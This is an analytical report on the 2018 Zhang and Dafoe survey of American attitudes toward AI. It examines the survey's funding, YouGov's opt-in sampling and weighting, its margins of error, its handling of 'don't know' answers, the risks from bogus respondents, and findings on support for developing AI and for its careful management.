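# The 2019 Oxford Survey of American Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence

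## Who ran the survey and why

Two political scientists, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, surveyed 2,000 American adults about their views on artificial intelligence (AI). The polling firm YouGov ran the questionnaire online from June 6 to 14, 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Their questions covered general support for AI, 13 problems it might cause, trust in the organizations that build or oversee it, rivalry with China, jobs, and possible future machines that outperform the typical person at almost all economically useful work. The survey took place more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used a conversational AI system.

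### The authors and their center

Zhang was then a doctoral candidate at Yale and a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford. Dafoe directed the center and studied the international politics of AI as an associate professor at Oxford. They designed the survey together, and Zhang analyzed the data. Zhang later taught at Cornell and then at Syracuse University.

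GovAI was formed in 2018 and had five full-time researchers that year, according to its annual report. It succeeded a Yale research group started in 2016 and an Oxford program started in 2017. It was based at the Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom led research on humanity's prospects. GovAI focused on what it called transformative AI, meaning systems whose long-term effects might rival those of the industrial revolution. That focus helps explain why the questionnaire, unusually, included questions on possible human extinction as well as on data privacy and hiring software.

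The survey's usual name includes "Oxford" because it was based at the university in 2018. In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI could remain an Oxford research center only if he held both posts, which Oxford would not allow. The center therefore became an independent nonprofit, as it explained in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024.

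### Why ask the public

Technologists and policymakers had begun to discuss AI more often by 2018, but Zhang and Dafoe thought public opinion had shaped little of that discussion. They expected American opinion to become more influential, as it had in debates on immigration, free trade, international conflicts and climate change. Knowing what people believed would help officials write informed policy and show where experts might educate the public about the technology.

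Those two purposes can conflict, because officials should take the public's views into account if it is a stakeholder, but experts should try to change those views if they are misinformed. The 2019 report takes both approaches. For instance, respondents rated harm from AI as less likely and less serious than most other global risks, and the authors noted that some experts disagreed and called the gap a fruitful area for public education.

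*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper by Zhang and Dafoe (2020), made a fuller case for the work a year later. Companies, governments and civil society groups had by then published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI, but many of the principles conflict in practice. For example, a designer may struggle to make an algorithm's predictions more accurate and also treat everyone it affects equally. Zhang and Dafoe expected the choices between these principles to become political. They pointed to Google, which dissolved its AI ethics board after employees and outside groups protested against two of its members. The survey also asked many questions about trust because earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people's trust in companies, scientists and regulators was correlated with their acceptance of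 the technology.

Zhang's (2021) handbook review, *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, added cases in which the public had stopped a technology from being used. Voters in Austria, Italy and Switzerland used referendums to ban or phase out nuclear power. In 2020 British students protested against an algorithm that had predicted their exam grades, and officials discarded the grades.

These precedents show that the public can intervene, but they give little evidence of how often it does, because such a list leaves out technologies that spread without public opposition. For the general claim that opinion moves policy, the 2020 paper relies on Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw's study of American state governments from 1936 to 2014, which covers many issues that voters knew well. AI was still unfamiliar to much of the public in 2018, and the paper presents its growing political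 importance as an expectation.

### What earlier polls had asked

Several pollsters had already asked Americans about AI. Morning Consult, an American polling company, found in 2017 that 51% of Americans supported continuing AI research and 31% opposed it, and that nearly half were unfamiliar with AI by their own account. A poll by Northeastern University and Gallup, published in 2018, was far more positive, with 77% expecting AI to have a very or mostly positive effect on how people work and live over the next ten years and 23% expecting a negative one. The two polls asked about different things, and the Northeastern and Gallup figures add up to 100%, so they don't include anyone who was neutral or unsure.

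The European Commission's Eurobarometer asked residents of EU countries in 2017 for their views of robots and AI, including whether the technologies need careful management. Fewer than half of respondents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, ran polls in 2018 on AI in warfare, on jobs and privacy, and on competition with China. When Brookings asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, half the respondents said they did not know or declined to answer.

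According to Zhang and Dafoe, earlier surveys gave no way to compare public attitudes toward different AI problems. Most academic surveys had covered a single issue, such as autonomous weapons, algorithmic fairness or facial recognition. A few had covered several, but with different questions about each, so the answers didn't show which problems mattered more to people. The 2018 questionnaire used the same wording for all 13 problems. It also connected AI to separate polling on trust in technology companies, which had found strong distrust of Facebook in particular.

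In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *Artificial Intelligence*, the host asked Zhang whether any earlier survey had been as comprehensive. Zhang hesitated to rank them, credited the Eurobarometer with good work, and said the new survey's strength was its mix of near-term and long-term problems.

The survey covered so many topics that it could seldom ask people the reasons for their answers, and in the interview Zhang repeatedly responded to requests for explanations by calling for more research. In the opening pages of the 2019 report, Zhang and Dafoe call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive" and say that they will mostly just report results. They sometimes go further, for example in the chapter on China, where they advise on how to communicate the dangers of an arms race.

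### What "AI" meant in the survey

Respondents read a definition of AI before saying whether they supported it. The definition described AI as computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that "usually require human ..." and added that such systems can work without explicit human instructions. Respondents also saw five present-day uses of AI, chosen at random for each person from a list of 14 that included translation, image classification and disease diagnosis. Reading about disease diagnosis may make someone feel warmer toward AI than reading about a less appealing use. Random selection spreads such effects across the whole sample, so the averages don't depend on one particular set of five examples.

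The authors themselves used a different definition, "machine systems capable of sophisticated (intelligent) information processing," which doesn't compare machines with people. In a 2019 survey that Zhang cites in the 2021 review, 72% of AI researchers favored definitions based on technical function over ones that compare machines with humans. The definition shown to respondents was closer to how the public already talks about AI.

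The survey opened with questions about global risks, including harmful consequences of AI, before defining the term. In another part, the researchers deliberately left the term undefined to find out what people took it to mean. They gave each respondent one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and a list of ten products, and asked which products used it. Of those given "AI", 63% chose virtual assistants and 56% chose driverless cars. Fewer than half chose Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon, all of which used AI at the time.

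Carelessness probably explains part of this. Only 68% of those shown the term "robotics" ticked industrial robots, and people who went through the survey unusually quickly or slowly were more likely to leave the list blank. Even so, respondents who answered a question about "AI" without a definition may well have been thinking more of talking machines than of the software on their phones.

### Who paid

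The 2019 report and the 2020 paper list the same two funders, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures. The fund was part of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a project that the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center launched in 2017 to promote fairness, human autonomy and justice in automated systems. Its money came from the Knight Foundation, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, Omidyar Network and the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman.

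Good Ventures is a philanthropic foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had made potential risks from advanced AI one of its focus areas. Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for research led by Dafoe on the global politics of advanced AI. The money was for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary and move to Oxford. Open Philanthropy also recommended a gift of £323,646, then about $430,000, to Oxford for the same line of research. Good Ventures lists all three gifts in its records.

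None of these entries mentions a survey. They show that the foundation supported Dafoe's research program with roughly $729,000, but not how much of the money, if any, went to YouGov. Open Philanthropy remained a supporter. Dafoe singled it out among the center's supporters in GovAI's annual report for 2019, and by July 2022 its grants to GovAI had reached nearly $3 million, according to the reference entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

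The survey's choice of topics reflects the concerns of GovAI, and a funder with the same concerns had reason to support it. A commercial pollster in 2018 would hardly have asked about "value alignment" (whether AI systems act in line with human values) or about an AI failure that kills a tenth of humanity. The acknowledgments show how small this field was. They list Luke Muehlhauser among the people who gave feedback. An Open Philanthropy grant page, copied by the aggregator Granted AI, names him as the investigator of a $55 million grant to a think tank at Georgetown University. The acknowledgments also name Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. GovAI's 2019 annual report lists both as working at OpenAI, which was the survey's example of a nonprofit that respondents might trust to develop AI.

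Academics commonly take advice on their research, and no evidence has emerged that a funder wrote or vetted any of the questions. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance and published the full questionnaire, so readers can judge the wording. Respondents also ranked harm from AI near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks, a result that did not support the funder's priorities. Outside interests are more likely to have influenced the choice of questions than the results.

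### Publications, pilot and planned sequels

The 2019 report, the main publication, is more than a hundred pages long, most of them appendices with the question texts, raw answer counts and statistical tables. GovAI also published a web edition. Bloomberg and Vox were among the outlets that covered the report. Zhang and Dafoe presented the 2020 paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York that February. Its seven pages cover the 13 problems and the questions on trust. It leaves out the arms race experiment and the forecasts of advanced AI, and adds one new analysis of whether trust in institutions predicts support for AI. Its appendix is in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive for research data.

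Both build on a pilot survey that the authors ran on July 13 and 14, 2017, on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. People who take such tasks are not a cross-section of the country, so the pilot's figures are weak evidence about Americans in general. The pilot is useful mainly because it preceded the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, which was widely covered in the spring of 2018. It therefore helps show which of the later answers were partly due to that coverage.

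The authors meant the 2018 survey to be the first of several. With a new grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, they planned larger surveys that would include Europe, China and other countries. In January 2019 Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that the team was translating the questions into Chinese and adapting them to local conditions, and hoped to run the survey in China that year. The team was also preparing a survey of AI researchers.

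The survey of AI researchers ran in September and October 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported the views of 524 specialists and compared them with those of the American public in 2018. The European survey took longer. For *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, among them Zhang and Dafoe, polled more than 13,000 people in eleven countries, including the United States.

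The Chinese survey seems never to have appeared. GovAI's annual reports for 2019 and 2020 do not list one, and when Zhang reviewed the field in 2021, the Chinese figures on facial recognition came from another team's study. The planned comparison of American and Chinese opinion on the same questions is therefore missing, and the American survey's findings on relations with China are based only on American answers.

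Polling on AI has since grown. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. They still found a shortage of high-quality tracking studies, which ask comparable samples the same questions year after year.

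## How the sample was drawn and the answers were processed

Zhang and Dafoe describe their survey as nationally representative. YouGov questioned members of its own online panel, who had volunteered to take surveys, rather than Americans picked at random. It then selected and weighted them so that the final 2,000 resembled the country's adults on a short list of traits. Whether the results hold for Americans in general depends on how well that procedure works.

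### Matching volunteers to census records

According to GovAI's *Methodology*, the technical appendix to the 2019 report, YouGov built its sampling frame from the 2016 American Community Survey, a very large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. YouGov sorted the survey's records into groups and drew at random from each. Records that represent more people were more likely to be drawn. The resulting frame was a list with roughly the same mix of people as the adult population.

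YouGov then used sample matching, looking for panel members who resembled the people in the frame. For example, it would match a record of a 58-year-old Black man with a high school diploma to a panelist of about that age, gender, race and education. YouGov interviewed 2,387 panelists and matched them down to 2,000 on those four traits. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe write that YouGov drew a random sample from the adult population. That random draw was of census records, and volunteers answered the questions about AI in place of the people in those records.

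Matching is never perfect, because some kinds of people are scarce on any panel. YouGov corrected for the remaining differences by weighting, which means counting some respondents for more than one person and others for less. It pooled the 2,000 respondents with the frame and ran a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating a probability from several traits at once. In simplified form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × gender + b₃ × race + b₄ × education + b₅ × region

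The propensity score p is the probability that a person with given traits comes from the frame rather than the sample. The sample has too few people with high scores. YouGov sorted everyone into ten bands by score, each holding a tenth of the frame. If a band holds only 8% of the respondents, each of them counts as 10/8, or 1.25 people, while each respondent in a band with 12.5% of the respondents counts as 0.8.

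YouGov adjusted the weights again to match the 2016 presidential vote and every combination of gender, four age groups, four racial groups and four levels of education. That makes 128 combinations, with fewer than 16 respondents in each on average. Including the vote helps because a sample weighted only by demographic traits can still be politically lopsided. Before weighting, this sample had 699 Democrats and 470 Republicans.

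The weights changed the results very little. The share of respondents who strongly supported developing AI, for example, was 12.65% before weighting and 12.58% after. Other weighted and unweighted figures seldom differ by more than two percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe used the weights throughout, except when they combined individual forecasts of advanced AI into a single curve, because they had technical trouble including the weights there.

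None of these steps adjusts for interest in technology, and members of an online panel may well be more comfortable with it than the general public. About 36% of respondents had taken a college course in computer science, held a degree in computer science or engineering, or had programming experience. Support for developing AI was 58% in this group and 31% among everyone else. If 26% of the population had this background, overall support would be 38% rather than the reported 41%. An error of that size would not reverse the finding, but it is larger than the survey's margin of error.

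### Random subsets and the margin of error

To keep the survey short, Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent five randomly chosen global risks out of 15 and five randomly chosen AI problems out of 13. Each risk came with two questions and each problem with three, so rating all of them would have taken 69 answers per person. They did the same with the institutions in their two questions about trust, one on building AI and one on managing it.

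Random selection means that the people who rate one item don't differ systematically from those who rate another. The cost is precision. For a percentage p and n answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50%, where the margin is widest, 2,000 answers give plus or minus 2.2 points and 650 give plus or minus 3.8. The expected figures for the main question types are:

| Question | Items per person | Expected answers per item | Margin at 50% |
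|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI, forecasts of advanced AI | all | 2,000 | ±2.2 |
| Areas for US-China cooperation | 3 of 5 | 1,200 | ±2.8 |
| AI problems | 5 of 13 | 769 | ±3.5 |
| Trust to manage AI | 5 of 13 | 769 | ±3.5 |
| Global risks | 5 of 15 | 667 | ±3.8 |
| Trust to develop AI | 5 of 15 | 667 | ±3.8 |
| Experiments with four versions | 1 of 4 | 500 | ±4.4 |

Weighting widens these margins because counting some people more than others reduces the effective sample size. If weighting raised the variance by 20%, the first margin would grow to 2.4 points and the margin for global risks to 4.2. The small gap between weighted and unweighted results suggests the actual increase was modest.

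A comparison between two percentages is less certain than either percentage alone. Two percentages near 50%, each from about 667 people, have to differ by more than five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Estimates for small groups are even less certain. The sample had 176 people aged 73 or older, of whom about 68 would have rated any one AI problem, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points. For a group of that size, patterns that hold across all 13 problems are much more reliable than any single figure.

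All these margins account only for random sampling error. They also assume that the weighted volunteers can be treated as a random sample, which no formula can confirm.

### Two irregularities in the counts

If 2,000 people each rated five of the 15 risks, there would be 10,000 ratings, or an average of about 667 per risk. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, the appendix with the question texts and answer counts, lists 1,073 respondents for food crises. The other 14 risks average 628, and harm from AI has the fewest, at 573. The counts add up to 9,869, which is 131 fewer than 10,000.

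Zhang and Dafoe don't explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is that the survey software listed food crises twice. Drawing five entries from a list of 16 would show food crises to about 1,083 people and every other risk to about 625. About 167 people would draw food crises twice and so rate only four different risks. These figures are close to the published ones, although the actual shortfall was 131, not 167. Whatever the cause, the effect on the results was probably slight. The ratings remain comparable as long as chance still decided who saw which risk, and the margin of error for harm from AI is 4.1 points instead of 3.8.

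The other irregularity is in the text of the 2019 report and the 2020 paper. Both say that respondents rated five of 15 institutions in the question about managing AI, but the questionnaire lists only 13. The counts confirm that 13 is correct, since the listed institutions received exactly 10,000 ratings in total, an average of 769 each. The question about building AI did have 15 institutions.

Zhang and Dafoe placed the report's data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, where other researchers can examine such details themselves.

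### Analysis planned in advance

Before analyzing the answers, Zhang and Dafoe filed their analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research. This practice, called pre-registration, guards against p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report those that happen to look significant. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on noise therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

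The pre-registered plan covered nearly all of the analysis in the 2020 paper. The exception was a test of whether trust in institutions predicts support for AI, which Zhang and Dafoe label exploratory. Pre-registration makes it harder to choose results after seeing the data, but it doesn't correct a skewed sample or a leading question.

Zhang and Dafoe applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, to two sets of tests. The first set had ten tests of whether people connect terms such as "AI" and "robotics" with different products. The second compared how likely respondents thought each of the 13 problems was to affect people in the United States and around the world. With 13 tests, the threshold fell from 0.05 to about 0.004. Respondents rated data privacy problems 1.7 points more likely to affect people worldwide than people in the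 United States, with a p-value of 0.010. That difference would have been significant in a single test, but it was not significant after the correction.

Zhang and Dafoe report no correction for multiple comparisons in their regressions on demographic traits. The regression for support for AI has 19 coefficients, so about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none of the traits mattered. Several, including those for gender and programming experience, pass a much stricter threshold, so the main pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

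### What happened to "don't know"

Questions about likelihood offered seven ranges, from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%". Zhang and Dafoe converted each range to its midpoint, so "60-80%" became 70%. Almost every question also had a "don't know" option, which has no midpoint.

The researchers used mean recoding for averages and regressions, replacing each "don't know" or missing answer with the weighted average of the answers that people gave. This keeps all respondents in the analysis and follows the written procedures of a political science laboratory at Columbia University. If more than 10% of answers were missing, the researchers also added a variable to the regression that marked the people whose answers were missing. In the survey experiments, they checked whether some versions of a question drew more "don't know" answers than others.

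In an invented example, twelve people estimate the chance of some event. Nine of them answer 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 70, 90, 90 and 90%, and three say they don't know. The nine answers have a mean of 50% and a median of 30%. Mean recoding gives the other three people 50% each. The mean stays at 50%, but the median rises from 30% to 50%, a value nobody chose. The answers also look less spread out, and the calculation now treats 12 people as having answered, so the margin of error around the mean shrinks by about a quarter.

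The real data show the same effect, but smaller. Confidence was scored from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal). Based on the published percentages, people who gave an opinion of Facebook as a developer of AI averaged 0.79, but the 2019 report gives 0.85. For university researchers, the average falls from 1.60 to 1.56. Both changes fit a replacement value of about 1.3, roughly the average across all 15 institutions. The rule therefore moved the institutions' averages closer together and reduced the gap between these two from 0.81 to 0.71.

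The effect grows with the share of people who don't answer. About 10% didn't answer on support for AI, 23% on trust in a nonprofit such as OpenAI to develop it, and about 25% on whether automation would create more jobs than it eliminates. Mean recoding also explains why the median forecast of 54% for advanced AI matches none of the seven midpoints. It does not affect simple percentages, such as the 41% who supported developing AI, because these count "don't know" as a separate answer.

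### Hurried respondents

Half of the respondents finished the survey within 13 minutes, but the mean time was 105 minutes. A small number of people who leave the page open can produce such a gap. If most respondents took about 15 minutes, about 125 who came back to finish a day later would be enough to raise the mean to 105.

Zhang and Dafoe treated both very fast and very slow completion as signs of inattention when they analyzed the list of ten products. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives the regression. For people asked about AI, with time in minutes, it comes to

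boxes ticked = 3.58 + 0.14 × time − 0.14 × |time − 13|

The formula predicts 3.2 ticks for someone who took five minutes and 5.4 for someone who took 13. It also predicts 5.4 for someone who took an hour, because the two time terms cancel out above the median. So slow respondents ticked about as many boxes as people who took the median time, and there is evidence of carelessness only among fast respondents.

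The result also applies to this one question, where an unticked box may mean "no" or "I didn't look". On each of the other questions, at most about 3% of respondents skipped answering. This is only weak evidence that they answered carefully, since a careless person can click an answer as quickly as skip the question. The published questionnaire has no trap question, one that a sincere person would always answer correctly, so careless respondents cannot be counted directly.

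### The case against volunteer panels

Survey methodologists call panels like YouGov's "opt-in". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* defines the approach as recruiting people through sources such as banner ads and social media instead of selecting them randomly. Pew, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, recruits its own panel by picking households at random from address lists and inviting them by mail. *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) explains that this makes it hard for anyone to join repeatedly for money.

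Opt-in panels usually pay a small reward per survey, and some members click through without reading or lie about themselves to qualify. Pew Research Center calls these members bogus respondents. Its *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020), the evidence closest in time to the 2018 fieldwork, drew on more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. It put the share of bogus respondents in opt-in samples at 4 to 7%, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*.

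Newer figures are higher. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analyzed a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. Eighteen percent claimed at least one thing that was almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station or using a social network that Pew had invented. Mercer notes that speed checks miss most bogus respondents. Removing those who failed the trap questions improved the data but did not fully correct the errors. The sample came from Lucid Marketplace, which supplies respondents from many sources, and Pew set no demographic quotas. The 18% therefore shows a risk of opt-in polling but does not estimate the rate in YouGov's panel six years earlier.

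However, some of YouGov's own polls have been questioned. In December 2023, a poll it conducted with *The Economist* found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) called the survey "almost certainly wrong". Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question and got a figure close to 3%. The two pollsters also got different results on young people's views on abortion, and Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* points out that Pew's result, unlike YouGov's, was in line with many other polls.

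Bogus answers distort rare opinions most, because a few random clicks can double a figure of 3% but hardly move one of 40%. If 7% of the 2018 survey's sample was bogus and all of those people chose a supportive answer, the reported 41% support for AI would fall to about 37% among sincere respondents. That drop is a rough upper limit on the distortion. Bogus answers plausibly raised support somewhat, because careless people tend to pick options near the top of a list and the questionnaire prints "strongly support" first.

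Bogus respondents could distort the results by age more than the overall results, because they disproportionately claim to be under 30 or Hispanic. Mercer cites an earlier Pew study in which errors for these groups were nearly twice as large as for adults overall. Some of the enthusiasm for AI among the 702 respondents aged 18 to 37 could come from older people who misreported both their age and their views.

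Defenders of opt-in polling can reply that matching and weighting remove many of the errors that volunteering causes. If a panel has too many graduates or Democrats, YouGov's procedure corrects for that, and so also adjusts for opinions that correlate with education or party. This works as long as volunteers think like other people with the same traits. But the procedure can't detect false answers and may magnify them. It treats a middle-aged man who claims to be 22 as a 22-year-old, and gives his answers extra weight if the panel has too few young people.

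After weighting, Mercer's survey put Donald Trump and Kamala Harris at 48% each in the 2024 election, which was right for Harris and two points too low for Trump. This accuracy was partly luck, because sincere respondents leaned too far toward Harris and bogus ones, who often claimed to have voted for the winner, offset them. When Mercer removed the suspect cases, Harris led by three to seven points, depending on the method.

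The experiments in the 2018 survey are less vulnerable to these problems. When people are randomly assigned a version of a question, each version gets about the same share of bogus and unusually tech-minded respondents, so a difference between versions can't be due to who joined the panel. People who click at random weaken the measured effect, by about 5% if they make up 5% of the sample. Effects may also be larger or smaller among Americans who would never join a panel.

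## Support for developing AI and for managing it carefully

When asked about AI in general, about twice as many respondents supported developing it as opposed it, and more than eight in ten agreed that AI or robots need careful management.

### The support question and its examples

Respondents read the definition of AI and five examples of its use, then answered the question "How much do you support or oppose the development of AI?" Zhang and Dafoe report that 41% supported it (13% strongly and 28% somewhat) and 22% opposed it (9% strongly and 13% somewhat). Another 28% chose "neither support nor oppose", and 10% didn't know.

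Morning Consult's 2017 poll found more support for AI, at 51%, than Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey because fewer than one in five people took no side, compared with nearly two in five in the 2018 survey. Among those who took a side, 62% favored AI in Morning Consult's poll and 65% in Zhang and Dafoe's.

Most of the 14 examples were useful or harmless. Seven were services few people would object to: translation, diagnosing diseases, predicting who is at risk of them, blocking spam, legal research, detecting plagiarism and spotting abusive messages. Four were everyday conveniences or games. Only three seem likely to make a reader uneasy: identifying people from photos, predicting what they will buy, and helping to run factories and warehouses. The list did not include weapons, hiring software or criminal justice software, although the survey covered all three as possible problems.

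About 60% of respondents would have seen at least one of the two medical examples, and 36% would have seen the one about identifying people from photos. Random selection can't correct a bias in the list as a whole. To do that, the researchers would have needed a group who saw no examples or a group who saw worrying ones. They could still have measured the effect of individual examples, since about 714 people saw each one and 1,286 didn't, which is enough to detect differences of more than about five points. The 2019 report doesn't include this comparison.

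The question order may have lowered support, because 573 people rated the "harmful consequences" of AI among other global risks before being asked whether they supported it. On balance, the examples probably raised support, by an unknown amount. The 41% measures support for AI presented as a collection of mostly helpful services.

### Who supported AI

Support varied widely between groups. The table gives the percentages for four comparisons and the results of a regression that accounts for other traits.

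| Comparison | Support | Regression coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year degree or more / high school or less | 57% / 29% | 0.18 (0.06) |
| Household income over $100,000 / under $30,000 | 59% / 33% | 0.16 (0.08) |
| Men / women | 47% / 35% | 0.17 (0.05) |
| Computer science or programming experience / none | 58% / 31% | 0.30 (0.06) |

Zhang and Dafoe call these differences "robust to our multiple regression", meaning that they are still too large to attribute to chance after adjusting for other traits. Graduates, for example, tend to earn more than other people and are more likely to have studied computing, so a raw gap between graduates and others also reflects differences in income and computing education. The regression estimates how much support differs between, say, men and women who are alike on every other trait in the model. The model has 11 traits, including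 age, race, party and religion.

The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. One standard deviation was about 1.1 steps on the five-point scale. The model's baseline person is a white Republican woman under 38 who is Christian but not born-again, did not go to college, has no job or computing experience, and lives on less than $30,000 a year. Her predicted score is 0.27 standard deviations below average, which is almost exactly "neither support nor oppose". For a man with a degree, a household income above $100,000 and computing experience, but otherwise the same traits, the prediction is

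−0.27 + 0.17 + 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.54

or 0.54 standard deviations above average, close to "somewhat support".

The raw gap in support is 28 points between the most and least educated and 12 points between men and women, but the adjusted coefficients are nearly equal. Much of the education gap therefore overlaps with differences in other traits, such as income and experience with computers, while the gender gap overlaps less.

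Democrats were more supportive than Republicans (0.20), and people without a religion were more supportive than Christians (0.16). People aged 38 to 72 were less supportive than younger adults, by 0.16 to 0.18. Race and employment made no detectable difference. The evidence for income is the weakest of the four comparisons in the table. The 2019 report marks the income coefficient as significant at the 1% level, but it is only about twice its standard error, which is enough for the 5% level but not the 1% level, so one of the printed figures must be wrong.

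Computing experience has the largest coefficient of any trait, but the label is misleading because only 222 of the group's 735 members reported programming experience, while 501 had taken at least one college course in computer science. Within the group, holding a degree in computer science or engineering was associated with almost no additional support (0.05, with a standard error of 0.09). If technical expertise made people favor AI, the degree would probably matter more. An interest in technology could explain the result at least as well, since it might lead someone both to take a course and to like AI.

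Together, the 11 traits explain only about a tenth of the variation in support, judging by the model's overall test statistic. People of the same age, sex, education, income and party still disagreed a great deal about AI.

### Is it about jobs?

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic about AI. They cite an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which women, people with little education and low-paid workers held jobs at higher risk of automation. The same groups were less supportive of developing AI in the survey. They also cite a poll in which 19% of Americans earning under $50,000 thought they were likely to lose their job to automation, compared with 8% of those earning over $100,000.

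The survey can't test this idea because the analysis covered whether people had a job but not what the job was. A proper test would give each respondent's occupation a risk score and check whether the coefficients for gender, education and income shrank when that score was added to the model. The available evidence leans against the idea. Employed people were no less supportive than people without jobs, and people aged 54 to 72, many of whom had retired or soon would, were less supportive than people with most of their working lives ahead of them.

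The 2019 report suggests that the gender gap may come from women's broader wariness of new technology rather than from worry about losing jobs to machines. In earlier polls, American women were also more likely than men to consider genetically modified food unsafe and to oppose nuclear power plants and fracking, none of which has much to do with automation.

Polling from 2026 also suggests that people who worry more about their own jobs do not always have a more negative view of AI. In a spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 44% of Americans aged 30 to 49 worried about losing work to AI, compared with 29% of those under 30 (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026). Yet the younger group was no less pessimistic about what AI would do to the country. Some people may oppose AI out of concern for other people's jobs, but neither survey examined this.

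### What 82% agreed to

The question about careful management came from the 2017 Eurobarometer. Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave each respondent one of three statements and asked whether they totally agreed, tended to agree, tended to disagree or totally disagreed. There was a "don't know" option but no neutral one.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI and robots are technologies that require careful management" | 82% | 5% | 13% |
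| "AI is a technology that requires careful management" | 84% | 4% | 11% |
| "Robots are technologies that require careful management" | 82% | 8% | 10% |

The differences between the three versions were small enough to be due to chance, but with about 660 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. The overall figures of 82% agreeing and 6% disagreeing combine the three groups.

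In the European Union, 88% had agreed and 7% disagreed. The whole gap comes from the larger share of Americans with no opinion, 12% compared with 5% in the EU. Among people with an opinion, 93% agreed in both places. Among all respondents, American agreement was higher than in Hungary (80%) or Romania (75%) but well below the 96% in the Netherlands.

A large majority agreed that AI should be managed carefully, but the statement doesn't specify who should manage it, so a company testing its own products would count as managing it carefully. It also doesn't mention any rule or trade-off, such as slower progress or higher prices. Both supporters and opponents of developing AI could therefore agree with it. If 82% agreed and 41% supported developing AI, at least 23% of the sample must have done both, which is more than half of all supporters.

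The format may also have raised the figure, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit called acquiescence. It matters most when everyone sees a statement worded in the same direction. The experiment varied the name of the technology but not the direction of the statement, so it can't measure this effect.

In the same survey, only 21 to 27% of respondents agreed that "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate", with or without a time frame. People who agree with everything can therefore have made up no more than about a fifth of the sample, so at least 60% agreed about careful management for some other reason. The most likely reason is that the statement is hard to dispute, since disagreeing comes close to recommending carelessness.

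For these reasons, the 82% is weak evidence of support for regulation. It shows that very few Americans in 2018 thought AI could be left entirely alone, but not how many wanted a law, or would have wanted one after hearing an argument against it. Agreement that someone should manage AI also came with uncertainty about who should do it, as the Brookings poll of the same year had found.

### Asking about regulation directly

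Later pollsters have asked more specific questions. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" in regulating AI. Of those surveyed, 68% said too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. This question specifies who would act and allows criticism of both too much and too little regulation, so it is much better evidence on regulation. Majorities in both parties answered "too little", including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans.

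Even so, the question didn't mention a cost or a specific rule, and respondents agreed less about who should lead regulation. In the spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% preferred the states, and 33% weren't sure.

A poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, is closer to the 2018 statement. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation. Since people could call every goal important, the poll doesn't measure how many would accept less innovation in exchange for more control.

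The two questions measure different things, so the fall from 82% to 68% does not show that concern declined. Nobody knows how Americans would have answered Annenberg's question in 2018, when fewer of them had an opinion about AI and there was less regulation to judge.

### What people thought AI was

Zhang and Dafoe report that 64% of those who saw the term "artificial intelligence (AI)" in the experiment on technology terms chose social robots as a product that used it, more than chose any other product. Google Search and Facebook's photo tagging were each chosen by 36%, Google Translate by 29%, and recommendations on Netflix and Amazon by 28%.

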